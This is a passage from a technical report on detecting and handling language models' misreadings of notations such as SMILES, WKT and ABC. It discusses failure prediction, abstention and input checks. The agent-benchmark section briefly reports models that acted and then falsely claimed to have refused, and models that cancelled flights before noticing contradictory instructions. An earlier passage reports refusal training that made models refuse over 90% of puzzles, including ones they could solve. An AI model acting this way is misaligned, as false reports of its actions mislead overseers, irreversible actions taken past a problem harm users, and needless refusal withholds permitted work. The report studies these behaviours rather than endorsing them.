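Asking later didn't reliably help. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 500 multi-step software tasks and gave a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at predicting success after submitting an answer than after their first step. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

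A model's choice to look something up can also be a warning that it will answer wrongly. In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) let four Qwen3 models either answer science questions directly or search for missing knowledge first. The models searched 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. For a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is 0.5 plus half that difference, which gives about 0.64 to 0.68. Searching may have changed some of the answers, so this is only a rough measure of how well the models could predict their errors beforehand.

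In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had models rank exam questions, in groups of four, by how hard they would find them. The larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than the others (68.3% against 68.7%).

These figures are weaker evidence about predicting failure than they seem. In each pair of questions, the one the model got wrong counted as harder. If it got both right or both wrong, the one on which it used more tokens counted as harder. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly, so in roughly three-quarters of the pairs both answers were right and the order depended only on length. A model could therefore do well on this test by predicting which answers would be longer.

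*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities, two of which are relevant here. In one test, the model answered a hard question and then said whether it knew how to solve it. In the other, it gave a percentage confidence along with its answer. The models beat random baselines overall, and more advanced models tended to do better. But on the set of tests that included the first test, even the weakest of three human groups scored 51% higher than the median model.

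Neither score shows whether a model can tell its successes from its failures. If a model gets 20% of the questions right and always says it doesn't know, it scores 80 out of 100 on the first test. If it always states a confidence of 20%, it gets a perfect score on the second, which compares average confidence with average accuracy. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both cases.

The studies also seem to disagree on whether better models are better at predicting their own failures. Barkan and colleagues found such a trend only among Claude models, the Self-Execution Benchmark found an advantage for size but not for reasoning, and AwarenessBench found one for advanced models in general. This is partly because they measured different things. For example, the AwarenessBench trend is for a total score that also covers social norms and planning, so it is the weakest evidence of the three here.

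*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models assess themselves, reports that models have particular trouble predicting difficulty in hard or unfamiliar settings. A rare notation is unfamiliar, so a model's stated confidence may be least reliable where a deployer needs it most. The chemistry model that expressed doubt more often about basic errors than about subtle ones fits this pattern. Training can improve a model's estimates, as the next section describes.

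### Measuring how unfamiliar the text is

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it))

where P is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Take a four-token string whose tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these give 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

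*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a strong correlation between a statement's perplexity and how often its word sequences appear in a model's training data. It tested this on the OLMo models, whose training data is public. So perplexity is a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity, but a model doesn't necessarily misread an unfamiliar text.

Perplexity can be a poor guide to whether a model will misread a sound input. In `POINT(-89.35527 43.12418)`, the last few digits are nearly random, so no model can predict them and the perplexity is high. Copying them or comparing them with another number is still easy. A chain of 40 carbons is written as 40 `C`s in a row. After the first few, each `C` is easy to predict, so the perplexity is low, but a model can easily lose count. `POINT(2 48)` also looks ordinary, and a model may still mistake the latitude for the longitude.

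In the experiment with altered programming rules, familiar symbols with swapped meanings also caused more errors on short programs than the much stranger-looking ancient script.

Perplexity isn't always good at detecting unfamiliar text either. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that examines the model's internal representation of each token. The researchers tested how well each method could tell familiar kinds of text from others, such as casual dialogues or software manuals, using a small summarisation model trained on BBC articles and a small English–French translation model. They calculated perplexity on the model's output, not the input.

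| Method | Average AUROC, summarisation | Average AUROC, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| AP-OOD, applied to the output | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| AP-OOD, applied to the input | 0.99 | 0.75 |

For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Hofmann and colleagues mention a likely reason when they describe earlier work, in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is useless as a summary but very predictable, so its perplexity is low.

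AP-OOD does better partly because it learns to give some tokens more weight than others when it averages them. It then measures how far this weighted average is from the one for familiar texts. A plain average can hide the difference between two texts. For example, if a familiar text has two tokens with the internal values (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). The weighting could matter a lot in a long molecule or score, where one rare symbol can change the meaning.

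Even so, the advantage was small for translation. When the cut-off was set to accept 95% of familiar texts, AP-OOD on the output accepted 70% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77% for perplexity. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that detecting unfamiliar input is a different goal from predicting which prompts a model will answer wrongly. Familiar input is also harder to define for a general-purpose model, whose training data is vast and often secret.

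### Looking inside the model

With access to the model's weights, a tester can train a classifier to predict failure directly. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) did this for damaged prose. They deleted words, replaced them, scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences, without changing the correct answer. Five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters then answered science, reading-comprehension and common-sense questions.

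The classifier used only the activations from the first layer at the end of the prompt, so it could give a warning before the model wrote anything. Its average AUROC for predicting a wrong answer was 0.78. When Garg and Beck flagged the 10% of inputs with the highest risk scores, they caught 16% to 33% of the failures, and 58% to 77% of the flagged inputs were failures.

A separate classifier for whether the text was damaged at all had an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that detecting damaged input and predicting the model's failure are different problems. A nearly perfect damage detector could not have distinguished the damaged inputs the model would handle from those it wouldn't.

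The 0.78 may also be somewhat too high for sound inputs. Garg and Beck combined lightly and heavily damaged texts, and heavy damage causes more failures. The classifier could therefore score well partly by estimating the amount of damage, which would not help with sound inputs because they have none. Garg and Beck controlled for the amount of damage in another analysis but not in this one.

Internal signals can also weaken as text becomes less familiar. Haller and colleagues trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of ten open-weight models. They then added typos or stray punctuation to the statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new classifiers on each altered version, so a drop in performance couldn't be due to using a classifier on text it wasn't trained for.

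For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the simplest original statements and fell as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for exam questions that the model answered correctly as for the full set. Perplexity didn't fully explain the decline, though, because translation weakened the signal more than its very small increase in perplexity would predict. Changes also weakened the signal only slightly in some subjects with high perplexity, such as electrical engineering, but substantially in more familiar ones, such as US history.

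These classifiers detect whether a statement is true, not whether the model has read it correctly. Still, the results suggest that a failure detector trained on English prose may be unreliable on SMILES. The detector needs training examples in the format itself, and tests on strings from programs and of lengths that were not in its training data.

One study, *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (Kenneth, Adams and colleagues, 2026), did look at SMILES. It examined a version of MolFormer, a model trained only on canonical SMILES strings. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and compared these features for different versions of a string.

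Rewriting a string in a valid but non-canonical way changed the features more than corrupting it did. Many early features track the position of a symbol, and starting the string from another atom moves all the symbols. Errors in marking which atoms are aromatic had some of the smallest effects, even though they make the string invalid. One late feature responded to both kinds of change, and Kenneth and colleagues suggest that it may detect whether a string is canonical and valid.

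An alarm based on that feature could flag the sound string `OC(C)C` along with the broken `CC(C)O)`. The study doesn't report whether MolFormer misread the non-canonical strings, so it can't show that a larger internal change makes an error more likely. MolFormer is also a specialised model that represents molecules and doesn't answer questions. A chat model that has seen many spellings of each molecule may be less affected.

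### Comparing answers to equivalent rewrites

The last signal is whether the model's answer changes when a program rewrites the input without changing its meaning. For example, `CC(C)O` can become `OC(C)C`, a polygon can start from another corner, and a tune can use a different default note length. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. This test needs no access to the model's internals.

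Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested this idea with numbers by rewriting the quantities in 3,600 short arithmetic problems as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or smaller units (2 metres became 200 centimetres, for example). Five open-weight systems answered 97% to 99.6% of the original problems correctly. They got every version of a problem right 85% to 98% of the time.

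This is also the study mentioned earlier in which a strict parser misgraded answers. The prompt asked for a number without specifying its format, and the parser rejected forms such as `1.494 x 10^4`. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.5% on problems in scientific notation. After Atta-Duncan converted such answers to a form the parser accepted, the score rose to 99.6%.

Mistral got only 70% of the unit-converted problems right, and 265 of its 301 failures were off by an exact power of ten. In one example, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the question asks for the total length in metres. Mistral calculated 3630 centimetres but answered "3630 meters", when the right answer is 36.3. It had evidently read the numbers correctly but got the unit wrong. The question looks ordinary, so perplexity would probably not have given a warning.

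Atta-Duncan then compared ways of using disagreement as a warning, on 120 of the problems. Each method used three calls per problem and took the majority answer. One method rewrote the quantities, and another kept them and paraphrased the surrounding words. Any result short of three matching answers counted as a flag. Across all systems and settings, there were 1,200 decisions for each method:

- Rewriting the quantities raised 122 flags, of which 1 was useful and 121 were false alarms.
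- Paraphrasing raised 15 flags.

Rewriting was no better than paraphrasing at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it would have sent far more correct answers for checking. But the majority answer was almost always right with either method, so there were very few wrong answers to catch. Atta-Duncan therefore treats the result as a lack of support for rewriting, not as proof that the two methods are equally good. Many of the 121 false alarms may also have flagged real failures, where the model failed on one version but the other two outvoted it and the majority answer was right.

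Disagreement can detect failures very well in other circumstances, as in the main results. Mistral failed 301 unit-converted problems but had correctly answered the original versions of 288 of them. Comparing the two answers would have flagged at least 288 of the 301 failures, and only 7 of the 699 correct answers. Deployers worry about this situation, where the input arrives in a form that the model handles badly.

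In that situation, though, the deployer already has a program that converts the input into a form the model handles well, so it is simpler to use only the converted version. Disagreement is more useful before deployment, for finding which forms the model handles badly, or when no form is clearly better than the others.

Agreement can also be misleading when all the versions depend on the same convention. If a model mistakes the first coordinate for the latitude, it will do so whichever corner the polygon starts from, and three matching answers will all be wrong. Rewrites within one notation mainly reveal mistakes in tracking symbols. To reveal a misunderstood convention, at least one version has to state it, for example by labelling each number as latitude or longitude.

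### How many of the warnings are right

Even a good signal can produce mostly false alarms if misreadings are rare. Suppose that a model receives 1,000 sound inputs and misreads 50 of them. A signal marks 30 of the 50, along with 38 of the 950 that the model reads correctly:

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Read correctly | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

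The signal catches 60% of the misreadings, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But only 30 of its 68 warnings (44%) are correct, and it misses 20 misreadings. The model misreads about 2% of the inputs without a warning, compared with 5% of all inputs.

The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on how common misreadings are. If the model misread only 10 of the 1,000 inputs, the same signal would mark 6 of them and about 40 others, so 13% of its warnings would be right. If the model misread 200, 79% would be right. A signal that does very well on difficult test inputs can therefore give mostly false warnings in everyday use, where misreadings are rarer.

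The signal in this example is also better than the classifier for damaged prose. When Garg and Beck flagged a tenth of the inputs, they caught 26% of the failures on average. Their figures imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 3% to 5%. Most of the warnings were right because failures made up about a quarter of the inputs. If 50 of 1,000 inputs were misread, a classifier with the same rates would catch 13 misreadings, miss 37, and raise 30 to 50 false alarms, so between 20% and 30% of its warnings would be right.

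## Getting the model to flag, ask or decline

A deployer can look for signs that a model has misread its input, but it is more convenient if the model reports the problem itself. Models rarely do this unprompted, partly because the usual way of grading them rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of reading a molecule correctly, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores nothing, so the model scores higher by guessing, however poor its chances are. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument and lists ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave only partial credit.

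The proposed remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that an answer should require. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than t(1 − p). Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t.

The penalty, t/(1 − t), is 1 when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 9 when t is 0.9. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when t is 0.5, because it would gain 0.2 points on average. It should abstain when t is 0.75, because answering would lose 0.6 points on average. A deployer can also derive t from the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, then t/(1 − t) = 19 and t is 0.95.

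*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating the penalty for errors in the prompt. The test then also shows whether a model abstains more often when the penalty is higher.

For a format test, this rule should change so that a flag earns 1 when the input is broken, because flagging is then the right answer. Models usually overestimate p, so the deployer may also have to state a higher threshold than the one they want.

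### Leave room for a flag in the answer

The easiest change is to let the model answer "unknown". Software often requires answers in a fixed set of fields, and if a field doesn't allow "unknown", the model must either invent a value or break the required format.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested 13 models on questions with no answer. In one set, the input was a social media post with its number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, and the question was how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value, or in a form that required a value in every field. The table shows how often six of them invented a reaction, as a percentage:

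| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's result depended on whether the form offered a way to decline. The other models benefited much less from that option. Usman also ran five small open models with software that restricted their output to valid forms. In about 200 runs, none chose "insufficient evidence" for the mood, the themes or the quoted reaction.

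Haiku's figure in the last column is 0% because it refused to fill in the form and explained why in prose. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 runs. These replies are honest, but a program expecting the form would treat them as errors.

The type of field also affects whether the model makes something up. Another set of inputs was support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 picked a mood for the customer from a required list, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in that field.

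A form for specialised notations can therefore give each field its own status. Suppose a user pastes `POLYGON((2 48, 3 48, 3 49, 2 49, 2 48))` without stating the coordinate order, and asks how many corners the area has and which country it is in. A good reply would be:

| Field | Status | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of corners | Read | 4 | |
| Country | Needs information | | France if longitude comes first, open sea if latitude does |

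The other permitted statuses would be "input broken" and "cannot read reliably", so the user would know whether to correct the input or convert it. The receiving program should discard any value whose status isn't "read". It is uncertain how much separate statuses would increase flagging, since rewording the request had mixed results in the beam and disk experiment.

It is also unclear how often the models would choose "insufficient evidence" unnecessarily if the form offered it. When the tickets did include a transcript, all four commercial models filled in the required fields correctly every time, so their refusals weren't general caution, but that form didn't offer the option. Results may not carry over between formats either. Sonnet, for example, invented the crowd's reaction in 90% of runs but never invented the customer's words.

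All of these inputs were readable but incomplete. The experiment shows how a form can keep a model from flagging a problem, but it didn't test whether models notice that they have misread a notation.

### Tell the model when to decline

An instruction in the prompt takes almost as little effort, but the answer form can override it. When Usman told models not to infer people's mood, invented answers in prose fell from 39% to 4%. When the models had to answer in the required form, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six, including GPT-5.5, although each model had only ten runs.

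Results vary widely even when the input is prose. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used two sentences to tell models to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. On a mixture of mathematics, history and science questions, this instruction led Qwen3-4B to abstain on 75% of the unanswerable questions, up from 47%, and it wrongly abstained on only 0.6% of the answerable ones.

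In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much less success with 12 reasoning models. One instruction told the models to answer only if confident, and another told them to criticise unreasonable problems. On three of four sets of flawed mathematics problems, neither instruction changed the abstention rate by more than 1.4 percentage points. On the fourth, abstention rose from 0.5% to 12% with one instruction and 15% with the other, but the instruction about confidence lowered accuracy on sound problems by 5 points.

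Wording may explain part of the difference, because Li and Gu's instruction names the exact condition for abstaining. But the two studies also started from very different abstention rates, 47% or more in one and under 10% in the other, so they probably also counted abstentions differently. It seems sensible for a prompt about an input format to name the conditions precisely, for example by telling the model to flag a SMILES string if a parenthesis or ring digit has no partner, or if an atom has too many bonds.

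Instructions seem to work less well when the input is sound but too hard for the model, which is the closer parallel to misreading. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this with Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. They told Qwen3-32B that it could say when it couldn't solve a puzzle. Among the hardest puzzles, it declined only about 30% of those it couldn't solve, and also about 10% of those it could.

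### Check readability before the task

Asking the model a separate question about the input requires one more call. This worked well for some models on impossible designs but often caused false alarms on ambiguous questions. An overconfident model is also likely to answer yes to "Can you read this?"

A reading probe is a better check. For a molecule, the deployer can ask the model which atoms are in each ring, get the same information from a parser, and continue only if the answers match. If no parser is available, the model can restate the input for the user to confirm, for example as "eight eighth notes, rising from middle C to the next C". None of these studies measured how many misreadings such a check would prevent.

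If the model's reasoning is visible, a program can also check it for doubts that the final answer leaves out. Xie and colleagues collected 102 phrases that signal doubt, like "impossible to determine". They ran each model on sound problems, measured how dense these phrases became in each run, and set a limit that few runs exceeded. On new problems, the program stopped the model whenever the density exceeded that limit. It stopped the model on 49% to 75% of the flawed problems, depending on the set, and on 3% to 6% of the sound ones.

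Setting the limit requires only sound examples, which are easy to collect for any format. However, Xie and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science, and a model that confidently misreads `CC(C)O` as `CCCO` will not express doubt.

### Train the model to decline

Training is the most expensive option and requires access to the model's weights or a provider's training service. Guan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the scoring rule above with t = 0.5.

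Because the models rarely refused on their own, the method, called CaRL, also turns failures into examples of refusing. It cuts off a failed attempt just before the final answer, adds an apology and a summary of the progress so far, and gives this version a reward of 0. These are the percentages before and after training, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder:

| Model and puzzle | Right | Refused | Wrong |
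|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7 → 61.0 | 13.9 → 37.2 | 26.4 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3 → 67.3 | 7.9 → 32.5 | 28.9 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9 → 46.3 | 10.6 → 36.6 | 42.5 → 17.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8 → 44.9 | 18.6 → 38.9 | 30.6 → 16.3 |

The CaRL training included no Sudoku, so the tendency to refuse carried over to another kind of puzzle, where it lowered the larger model's accuracy by 6 points. But Sudoku is common and has a simple layout, and Guan and colleagues tested no specialised notations.

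Their comparisons support the argument about grading. When a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B's refusals on Countdown fell from 13.9% to 0.3%. But scoring refusals above wrong answers isn't always enough. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and no added refusals, Qwen3-14B refused 24.6% of the puzzles and Qwen3-8B only 0.5%. A model that rarely refuses has little chance to learn that refusing scores better than answering wrongly.

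Training on a fixed collection of right answers and refusals worked on Countdown but failed on Sudoku, where both models refused more than 90% of the puzzles and solved none. A deployer who trains a model to decline should therefore keep at least one format out of the training and use it to test whether the model declines inputs it can read.

Li and Gu changed when a model abstains by training it on a single problem. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the rate for the first 16 minutes. They gave their two-sentence instruction to one copy of the model, and in ten training steps moved a second copy's predictions towards those of the first. The trained copy then worked without the instruction. The table shows percentages:

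| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0 | 0.0 | 90.6 |
| with the instruction | 74.8 | 0.6 | 90.3 |
| after training | 86.1 | 3.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8 | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| with the instruction | 78.7 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| after training | 85.9 | 2.6 | 89.1 |

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did worse after this training than with the instruction alone. For all three models, the gains extended from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science, but Li and Gu didn't test specialised notations separately.

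Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored had no such effect. The successful training did not make Qwen3-4B better at detecting missing information. A classifier applied to its activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after. But when the model noted in its reasoning that information was missing, it answered anyway in only 5% of cases after training, down from 43%. The method should therefore help with faults that a model already recognises, such as a carbon with five bonds, but probably not with a notation it misreads.

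Training may also be a worse choice than the instruction when few inputs are faulty. Compared with the instruction, training made Qwen3-4B catch 11 more of every 100 unanswerable questions but wrongly decline 2.6 more of every 100 answerable ones. If fewer than about one input in five is faulty, training therefore adds more false alarms than catches.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding efficient reasoning can also increase abstention. The study's grader accepts replies in which the model says it doesn't support a type of input, which is close to "I can't read this notation".

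### When asking is better than declining

Asking the user is better than refusing when the possible readings lead to different answers, the user knows which reading is right, and the model could do the task once told. If the user only wants to know how many corners a polygon has, for example, the coordinate order doesn't matter and the model has no reason to ask.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues argue in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) that the choice also depends on what the model knows. In their example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. A model should ask which film the user means if it knows both answers, but if it knows only one, it has no alternative to offer.

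The CircleClar method has a model list the possible answers, write a more specific question for each, and then answer those questions afresh. It keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives it again. If several answers remain, the model should ask; if one remains, it should answer; and if none remain, it should decline. In tests on general-knowledge questions and database queries, CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in 7 of 12 comparisons.

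This approach could fail on format conventions. A model that always assumes longitude comes first would find only one answer for `POINT(2 48)` and give it without asking. Su and Cardie also found that models rarely ask even when they can detect an ambiguity. But a deployer knows the common conventions in advance, so a program can ask about them whenever the input doesn't specify one.

Tang and colleagues require a clarified question to have exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. A question to the user can meet the same standard by naming the missing fact and showing what each option would change:

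| Input | Question to the user |
|---|---|
| SMILES: `C#C=C` | The middle carbon has five bonds, which is impossible. Did you mean propyne (`C#CC`) or allene (`C=C=C`)? |
| WKT: `POINT(2 48)` | Does longitude or latitude come first? The point is in France if it's longitude and off Somalia if it's latitude. |
| Floor plan: a table with the box `[1.2,2.0,2.8,3.2]` | Are these two opposite corners, or a corner followed by width and height? The table is 1.6 by 1.2 metres in the first case and 2.8 by 3.2 in the second. |
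| ABC: `DFAd\|` under `M:4/4`, with no `L:` line | By default these are eighth notes and fill only half the bar. Did you mean quarter notes? |
| Citation: "Rule 56(a)" | Do you mean the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure or a state's rules? If a state's, which state? |

If the model can't follow the notation at all, these questions don't help, and it should ask for the same content in another form. In a batch job, where nobody can reply, the model should decline and record the reason.

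### Models that act

A model that can use tools may do damage before it reports a problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the model should carry out one task. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a broken tool, and the model should refuse it or ask for clarification. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

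Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out but held back on only 65.4% of the others, while Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and held back on 79.0%. The averages across all 17 models were 80.6% for acting and 59.1% for holding back.

When models should have held back, they did so and explained why in 59.9% of runs. In another 17.8%, they didn't act but gave no clear refusal or question. They went ahead in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have refused. For example, several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

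The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for a report. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it.

None of these tasks tested whether an agent can read a specialised notation. The closest were those with missing details or conflicting evidence. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and agents passed an average of 28% of its pairs. An agent that updates a land register could easily save a plot with swapped coordinates and notice the mistake only afterwards. The deployer can prevent this by blocking every tool that makes changes until a parser has accepted the input and the program has confirmed any convention the input doesn't state, such as the coordinate order.

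## Drawing the competence map and setting a rule for each format

One rule a deployer can set is to hold back an agent until a parser has accepted its input. The right rule for a format depends on how well the model reads it, which can vary with the task and the length of the input. A competence map records this in a table of reading accuracy, misses and false alarms, measured for each format, task and input size.

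### A small example

The numbers in this map are invented, but they follow the test design described earlier. Accuracy comes from the forced run, and misses and false alarms come from the free run.

| Input and reading task | Read correctly | 95% interval | Broken inputs missed | Misreadings missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES, up to 20 atoms: number of carbons | 300 of 300 | 98.7–100% | 12 of 60 | No misreadings | 3 of 300 |
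| SMILES, 21 to 40 atoms: number of carbons | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SMILES, over 40 atoms: number of carbons | 150 of 200 | 69–80% | 40 of 60 | 46 of 50 | 6 of 150 |
| SMILES with charges or isotopes: number of carbons | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| WKT, up to 20 corners: number of corners | 198 of 200 | 96.4–99.7% | 20 of 60 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 198 |
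| Score, clean image: highest note in a marked bar | 97 of 100 | 91.5–99.0% | 30 of 40 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 97 |
| Score, old scan: highest note in a marked bar | 57 of 100 | 47–66% | 36 of 40 | 40 of 43 | 4 of 57 |

The model read short SMILES strings without error but missed a fifth of the broken ones, so an input check is needed even where the model reads well. On long strings, it flagged only 4 of its 50 misreadings, so users can't assume it read a string correctly just because it raised no flag.

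Two rows are marked "unknown" because nobody has tested those inputs. The neighbouring rows aren't enough to fill them in. Accuracy on strings of 21 to 40 atoms probably lies between 75% and 100%, but the map doesn't show where it starts to fall. Leaving the rows out would be worse than guessing, because a program that looks up the rule for SMILES might then apply the rule for short strings to SMILES strings of any length.

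The map should also state the exact model version, prompt, available tools and test date, since changing any of these can change the results.

### Checking the input before the model gets it

A parser can catch most broken inputs before they reach the model. Malikussaid and Nuha (2025), in *VALID-Mol*, put such a check at the start of a system in which a chemist enters a molecule and a language model suggests an improved version. The same checks then run on every molecule in the model's reply. They have two stages:

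1. **Syntax.** A program removes spaces, rejects characters that SMILES doesn't use, and checks that parentheses and square brackets balance.
2. **Chemistry.** RDKit tries to build the molecule and applies chemical rules, such as the limit on how many bonds an atom can have.

`CC(C)O)` fails the syntax stage. `c1ccc2ccccc2c` passes it because it has no unbalanced brackets, but fails in RDKit because one ring never closes. `CC(C)(C)(C)C` is well formed but fails because one carbon has five bonds.

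Malikussaid and Nuha measured the effect only on the model's output. Without checks, 16.8% of all outputs were invalid and got through. That share fell to 7.5% with the syntax stage alone, 0.5% with the chemistry stage alone, and under 0.2% with both.

These figures overstate how well the checks work. The validity labels also came from RDKit, so it was bound to do well as a filter. The syntax stage caught 9.3% of outputs, exactly the share that didn't follow the required layout, so its score may reflect badly formatted replies more than broken SMILES.

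If the chemistry stage catches nearly everything, the main reason to check syntax first is to show the user what to fix, with an error message like "unbalanced parentheses" instead of "cannot parse to molecule".

An input check that removes spaces can silently change which molecule the model receives. If a user pastes `CCO CCO`, which is ethanol twice, and the program removes the space, the model receives `CCOCCO`, a solvent called 2-ethoxyethanol. The check should report what it can't accept and leave the string unchanged.

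Other formats can have the same two stages, with different rules:

| Format | Syntax check | Domain rule | Sound input that a model can still misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES | Brackets balance and every ring digit has a partner | No atom has too many bonds | `CC(C)O`, taken for `CCCO` |
| WKT | Every outline closes | No outline crosses itself, and the coordinates fall in the expected region | A polygon with a hole, treated as solid |
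| ABC | Headers and notes follow the standard | Every full bar adds up to the meter | `DFAd` in D major, with the F read as natural |
| Citation | Volume, series and page are in order | A lookup finds this case at this address | `916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29`, with 1123 taken for the cited page |

A parser can't catch any of the errors in the last column, because the inputs are valid. To catch them, the deployer has to give the model a reading probe and compare its answer with the parser's.

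The checker also needs testing. *VALID-Mol* checks finished molecules, and *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* checks tunes that models write in ABC notation. The music checkers were correct on all 32 scores built to test them. The researchers also made six changes to a correct tune, each breaking one property, and each change triggered only the intended check.

On 400 real folk tunes, the meter check agreed with the stated meter every time, but standard key-detection software agreed with the stated key for only 75%. A deployer who rejected a tune whenever that software disagreed with the stated key would turn away a quarter of them, many of which are probably valid.

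### Writing down what the system accepts

A scope statement lists the inputs a system accepts, precisely enough for a program to apply it. Naik and Krishnan (2026) provide a good example in *One molecule, many outputs; many molecules, one output*, although their system encodes molecules as circuits for a quantum computer and isn't a language model.

Apart from hydrogen, the encoder accepts only carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms, plus sulphur in aromatic rings. Bonds can be single, double, triple or aromatic, and each ring label must be a single digit. The encoder doesn't cover charges, isotopes, handedness, molecules in several pieces or fused aromatic rings. Only 2,356 of the 8,014 entries (29%) in Tox21, a collection of compounds with toxicity data, meet these rules, but anyone can check in advance which ones do.

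Whether the encoder accepts a molecule can depend on its notation. The encoder rejects naphthalene written as `c1ccc2ccccc2c1` because the molecule has two fused aromatic rings. It accepts the kekulised form, `C1=CC=C2C=CC=CC2=C1`, because the rule about aromatic rings applies only to strings with lower-case atoms. Rewriting every readable Tox21 entry in kekulised form would add 833 entries to the set the encoder accepts and remove 18.

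A deployer can avoid this problem by having a program convert every valid string to one standard spelling before checking the scope. The tests for the map should then use the same spelling.

A model can still misread an input that is in scope. Naik and Krishnan confirmed that for every accepted string, the connections in the circuit matched the bonds RDKit found. The input check worked, but the encoder in their simplest design then lost the difference between n-butyl acrylate and tert-butyl acrylate, two molecules with the same formula. It gave identical outputs for both, whatever values training gave its settings. In a collection of 232,191 accepted molecules, 1.19% shared their output with another molecule.

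For the invented map above, a scope statement might be: "SMILES for one molecule of up to 20 atoms, not counting hydrogen, with no charges or isotopes, after conversion to RDKit's canonical form."

### What transfers from chemistry's "applicability domain"

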